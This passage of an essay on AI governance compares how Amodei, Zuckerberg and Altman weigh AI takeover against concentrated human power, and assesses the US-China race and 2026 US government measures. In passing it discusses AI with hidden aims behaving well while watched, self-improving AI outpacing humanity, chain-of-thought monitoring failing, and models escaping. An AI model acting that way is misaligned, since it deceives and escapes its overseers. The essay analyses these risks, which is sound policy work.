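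According to Semafor, the disasters he considers plausible include AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. He wants democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. These aims conflict unless something slows the autocracies down, which explains why he supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China. If the restrictions set Chinese developers back six months, American companies could spend six months on safety and keep the same lead, though they would gain no safety if they spent the time racing one another.

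In January Amodei wanted governments to intervene only a little. He wrote that regulations often backfire and that they coerce people who doubt the risks and might be right. He thought much stronger action might well become necessary, but only after stronger evidence of imminent danger. Waiting for such evidence is sensible when dangers give clear warnings, but it is riskier with an AI that hides its intentions or a company that gains power gradually, because the evidence might come too late.

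Amodei also worries that governments will be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower AI development. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that he thought companies couldn't coordinate a slowdown without an exemption from US antitrust law. The next day he told CBS that it had always been very strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would accept some kind of joint governance by democratic governments.

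An antitrust exemption would affect both dangers. It would let rival companies slow down together, so none would lose ground by being careful. It would also let a handful of companies agree on how fast the whole industry should move, and they might set terms that newcomers couldn't meet. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported a slowdown provided that a few organisations couldn't control the mechanism and that many countries, fields and universities had a voice in it.

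### Zuckerberg on the balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg comes closest to reversing Alexander's ranking. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. The headline of Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) summarized his view as a claim that AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control. But Zuckerberg thinks that entity could be an AI itself. He fears a single dominant superintelligence whether or not it obeys anyone, and his remedy in both cases is to give everybody a superintelligence of their own.

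He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better representation. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

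The lawyer example depends on a court that both sides have to obey. A better lawyer doesn't help against an opponent who can ignore the judge, so equal access to AI wouldn't replace an authority strong enough to enforce the law. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, since he wants the police and the armed forces to keep more computing power than the people they restrain. But that leaves citizens weaker than the government, which is one of the powers he wants them to check.

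Access wouldn't be equal among private users either. Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power. Someone who spent $20 a month would compete with companies that could spend $1 billion, or 50 million times as much. A free superintelligent lawyer might still be very useful in a divorce, but it would do much less to stop a company from dominating an economy.

Zuckerberg also rejects the usual aim of alignment research, which he describes as perfecting a single benevolent superintelligence. In his view, people want incompatible things, so no single system could be benevolent to all of them. He defines alignment as making each person's agent share that person's goals, within legal and safety limits. He argues that people won't trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals'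 interests.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because widespread use would show only that people liked what the agents did when they could judge the results. An AI with hidden aims would have good reason to behave well in those situations. Billions of agents could also be copies of a few models and share a hidden fault, a risk Bostrom raised about laboratories that build on common code.

His treatment of AI that improves itself is more candid. He thinks any laboratory that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. But he also says that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. It could then surpass everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. He doesn't give the fraction, but it is easy to work out. If the system uses a share *f* of the world's computing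 power and everyone else uses the rest at the old efficiency, it pulls ahead when:

100 × *f* > 1 − *f*

Zuckerberg's safeguard is for people to direct the "significant majority" of the world's intelligence towards their own goals, and he wants companies to build enough data centres to make this possible. But people could have most of the computing power and still have only a small share of the intelligence. If a self-improving AI got a hundred times as much intelligence as everyone else from the same computing power, it would have most of the effective intelligence once it had more than 1/101, or about 1%, of the computing power. With 10% of the computing power, it would have about 92% of the effective intelligence. The safeguard works only if the AI honestly shares its improvements with everyone else almost as soon as it invents them, so it depends on the benevolent AI it was meant to make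 unnecessary.

He thinks the simplest way to keep a balance is for several laboratories to reach self-improvement at around the same time. Their systems could then check one another if at least some were benevolent, but he admits there may be no reason to expect this. He would let an AI choose its own goals, even ones that many people don't share, as long as people as a whole remain more powerful. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute objected that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" (Fortune, 2026). Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and to favour tools that people can control.

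Zuckerberg also suggests that companies should give the US government unfinished versions of their most advanced models, along with engineers, so that it can repair weaknesses in important computer systems before the public gets the models. This would help against hackers, but it would also give officials the best AI before anyone else outside the companies had it. Zuckerberg says that the government may need a period of advantage, but that period would also be useful to an official who wanted to entrench himself.

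Meta's independent board of directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and check whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg says it isn't in anybody's interest for him to decide alone. The arrangement is weak by Sutskever's standard, because Zuckerberg describes Meta as founder-controlled, and a controlling shareholder can usually replace the directors.

### Altman on the narrow middle path

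In a post of 14 September, Sam Altman says that humanity must avoid both losing control to AI and giving enormous power to one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He doesn't rank one danger above the other, and says humanity has to follow a "narrow middle path" between them. He calls loss of control unacceptable and says that a person or company that used AI to force its worldview on everyone else could produce an "extremely dystopian" world.

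In another post that day, he told Amodei that he saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before making AI development safer, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said existing safety policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models and paid too little attention to training. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He welcomed the idea of independent auditors and accepted that progress would be slower than it could be.

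A safety case written before training could catch a dangerous system earlier than a check before release. It doesn't limit concentrated power if the company judges its own case. An outside auditor with the right to publish objections could help with both dangers.

The description of a middle path also doesn't say how wide the path is or who should keep people on it. Altman's other remarks suggest different answers. On a podcast described in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said it was much better for the world to have several competing AI efforts with slightly different approaches. But Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI* reports a memo to OpenAI's staff that set out three possible futures, two of which involve central institutions. In one, an independent global authority supervises everyone who develops AI, and in another, a single collaborative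 laboratory does all the research and releases all the products. In the third, which he called horrible, one company's AI becomes so powerful that the company can eliminate its competitors. He guessed that it would begin by destroying everybody else's chips.

A joint laboratory would end the race that gives developers a reason to neglect safety. It would also be the single powerful AI project that Altman argued against on the podcast. His memo and podcast remarks can be consistent if he cares more about who controls the laboratory than about how many laboratories there are. In that case, who appoints its directors and whether its members could shut it down would matter most, as they would for Forethought's international project.

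In November, Altman and Brockman rejected the idea of gradually handing control over to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman said companies would have to guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers of control, and that it would be very bad if they treated the next four years like the last four. Brockman warned that a common way of monitoring AI, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out while solving a problem, may stop working. More advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

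Others in the industry may be less opposed to a handover. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay adapted from a Harvard lecture and presented as its author's own view, describes an expectation that competition will push owners to leave the economy to AI. This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' idea of gradual disempowerment. According to the essay, people in technology usually mention this expectation only in whispers.

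### Interests and arguments

Each of these men supports measures that could help his own company:

| Company head | What he supports | How his company could gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Limits on chip exports and a coordinated slowdown | Chinese competitors fall behind, and a joint slowdown protects whoever is ahead |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Personal AI agents, open source, and no delays to American releases | Meta plans to supply the agents, and open source makes it harder for rivals to charge high prices |
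| Altman (OpenAI) | Several competing laboratories that start on safety without waiting for new laws | OpenAI remains one of the few leaders and helps set the standards that laws may later adopt |

In the last week of October, Anthropic filed the document a US company needs to sell shares to the public, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This gave it a further interest in a reputation for caution, which may appeal to investors. Quartz had already interpreted Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

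These interests don't show that the arguments are wrong, and neither did O'Sullivan's charge against AI executives. Anyone can check whether equal access to AI would balance power, and the objections to Zuckerberg's plan would be just as strong if a charity had proposed it. Interests matter more when people have to take a speaker's word for something, such as what a secret model can do or how carefully a company tests it.

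As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. A company head would warn about it with 90% probability if it were real, and with 80% probability if it weren't, because the warning is good for business. Hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 53%. If the company head instead admitted something against his own interest, which he would do with 30% probability if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't, the estimate should rise to 75%.

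By this measure, Amodei's remark that it is strange for a private company to build this technology counts for more than his support for limits on Chinese competitors. Altman's acceptance of slower progress also counts for something, though less when his main rivals are slowing down too. All three men name both dangers even though they compete with one another, which is mildly reassuring about their sincerity. But they also share an interest in companies like theirs continuing to build advanced AI, and none of them disputes that they should.

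### The case for beating a rival state

Governments and companies often present the worst kind of concentrated control as a foreign threat. In July 2024 Altman wrote that the world had to choose between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments, with "no third option" (Fortune, 2024). He warned that authoritarian regimes would use AI to stay in power and threaten other countries. By September 2026 he worried that any one country could gain too much power.

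Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case for racing a month before Altman's article. As Rendall and colleagues summarise it, he argued that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, so the United States has to build it before China does. He also argued that winning would help with the control problem, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment. It could then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

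According to this argument, there is no need to trade one danger off against the other, because the same lead would protect people from both Chinese rule and misaligned AI. That holds only if the lead is longer than the time it takes to make a superintelligence safe. If safety work takes six months, a country that is a year ahead has time to do it, but one that is three months ahead doesn't. Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable. If he is right, there may be almost no time for safety work before competitors catch up. Racing could also shorten the lead by convincing China that it has to race as well.

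Rendall and colleagues answer that racing carries three serious risks. The simplest is that the United States might lose, since at most one side can win.

Another danger is war. States have attacked rivals they expected to become much stronger, and a country whose AI had begun to improve itself rapidly might look like such a rival. AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so both sides could go to war believing they would win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which already divides the United States and China. A race could also tempt governments to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, to save time in a crisis.

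War may be less likely than this suggests. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival. But during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than accept a threatening change in the balance of power.

The last risk is losing control of AI altogether. A race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes cooperation harder. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

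They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home. This matters a great deal for the comparison. Suppose a Chinese victory would lead to lasting tyranny with 50% probability and an American victory with 15%, and racing would raise the chance of an American victory from 60% to 80% (all invented figures). The risk of lasting tyranny would fall by:

0.20 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 7 percentage points

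A supporter of the race who assumed that an American victory meant freedom would claim a fall of 10 points. If racing also added 5 points to the risk of AI takeover, it would be worthwhile only if a takeover were less than 1.4 times as bad as lasting tyranny. Anyone who shares Alexander's ranking should therefore reject the race, even if they trust the US government much more than the Chinese one. The calculation leaves out war, which would further weaken the case for racing.

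Rendall and colleagues doubt that there is currently a race to win. China doesn't appear to be publicly trying to reach superintelligence first, and much of the talk about a race comes from American technology companies. The United States has also behaved inconsistently, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Their evidence about China is limited because a government could keep such a project secret. But if China isn't racing, American speeches about a race could persuade it to start.

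One proposal is that the United States should share solutions to the alignment problem with China, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a lock doesn't make a weapon more powerful, while a solution to alignment would make AI more useful to an autocrat, who could trust it to run his police and army. Sharing it would still be right if AI takeover were the greater danger, but the decision would be much harder for someone who is more afraid of permanent tyranny.

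### What the US government did in 2026

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They say his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Three government actions in 2026 nevertheless suggest that the administration was taking a larger role in deciding who could use advanced AI and how companies should develop it.

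A directive suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Suspending access to a model prevents outsiders from misusing it, but reduces the danger of the model escaping only if the company also has to stop running it internally, where many of the riskiest uses take place. If the company or the government can keep using a suspended model, fewer people have access to the best AI. Officials could also use the power to suspend models against their critics.

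On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could reduce the risk of losing control of AI if auditors can examine models during training and publish what they find. They could also expose an executive who tried to give a model a secret loyalty. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it when an audit found something serious. It gives the government little new legal power, so it concentrates power less than a compulsory licence would. It also does not restrain the president, who said he would choose the person to oversee it.

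On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) identifies him as the head of national intelligence. Companies find it harder to mislead a government that employs its own experts, which would have helped the council in the story of Apex AI. Such a government could also respond faster if an AI escaped. But intelligence agencies work in secret and answer to the president, and in nonplus's estimate, more than half of the risk from concentrated control involves a head of government. The force could increase that risk, depending on whether it only inspects the companies' models or can also use them, and on how much Congress and the courts can learn about its work.
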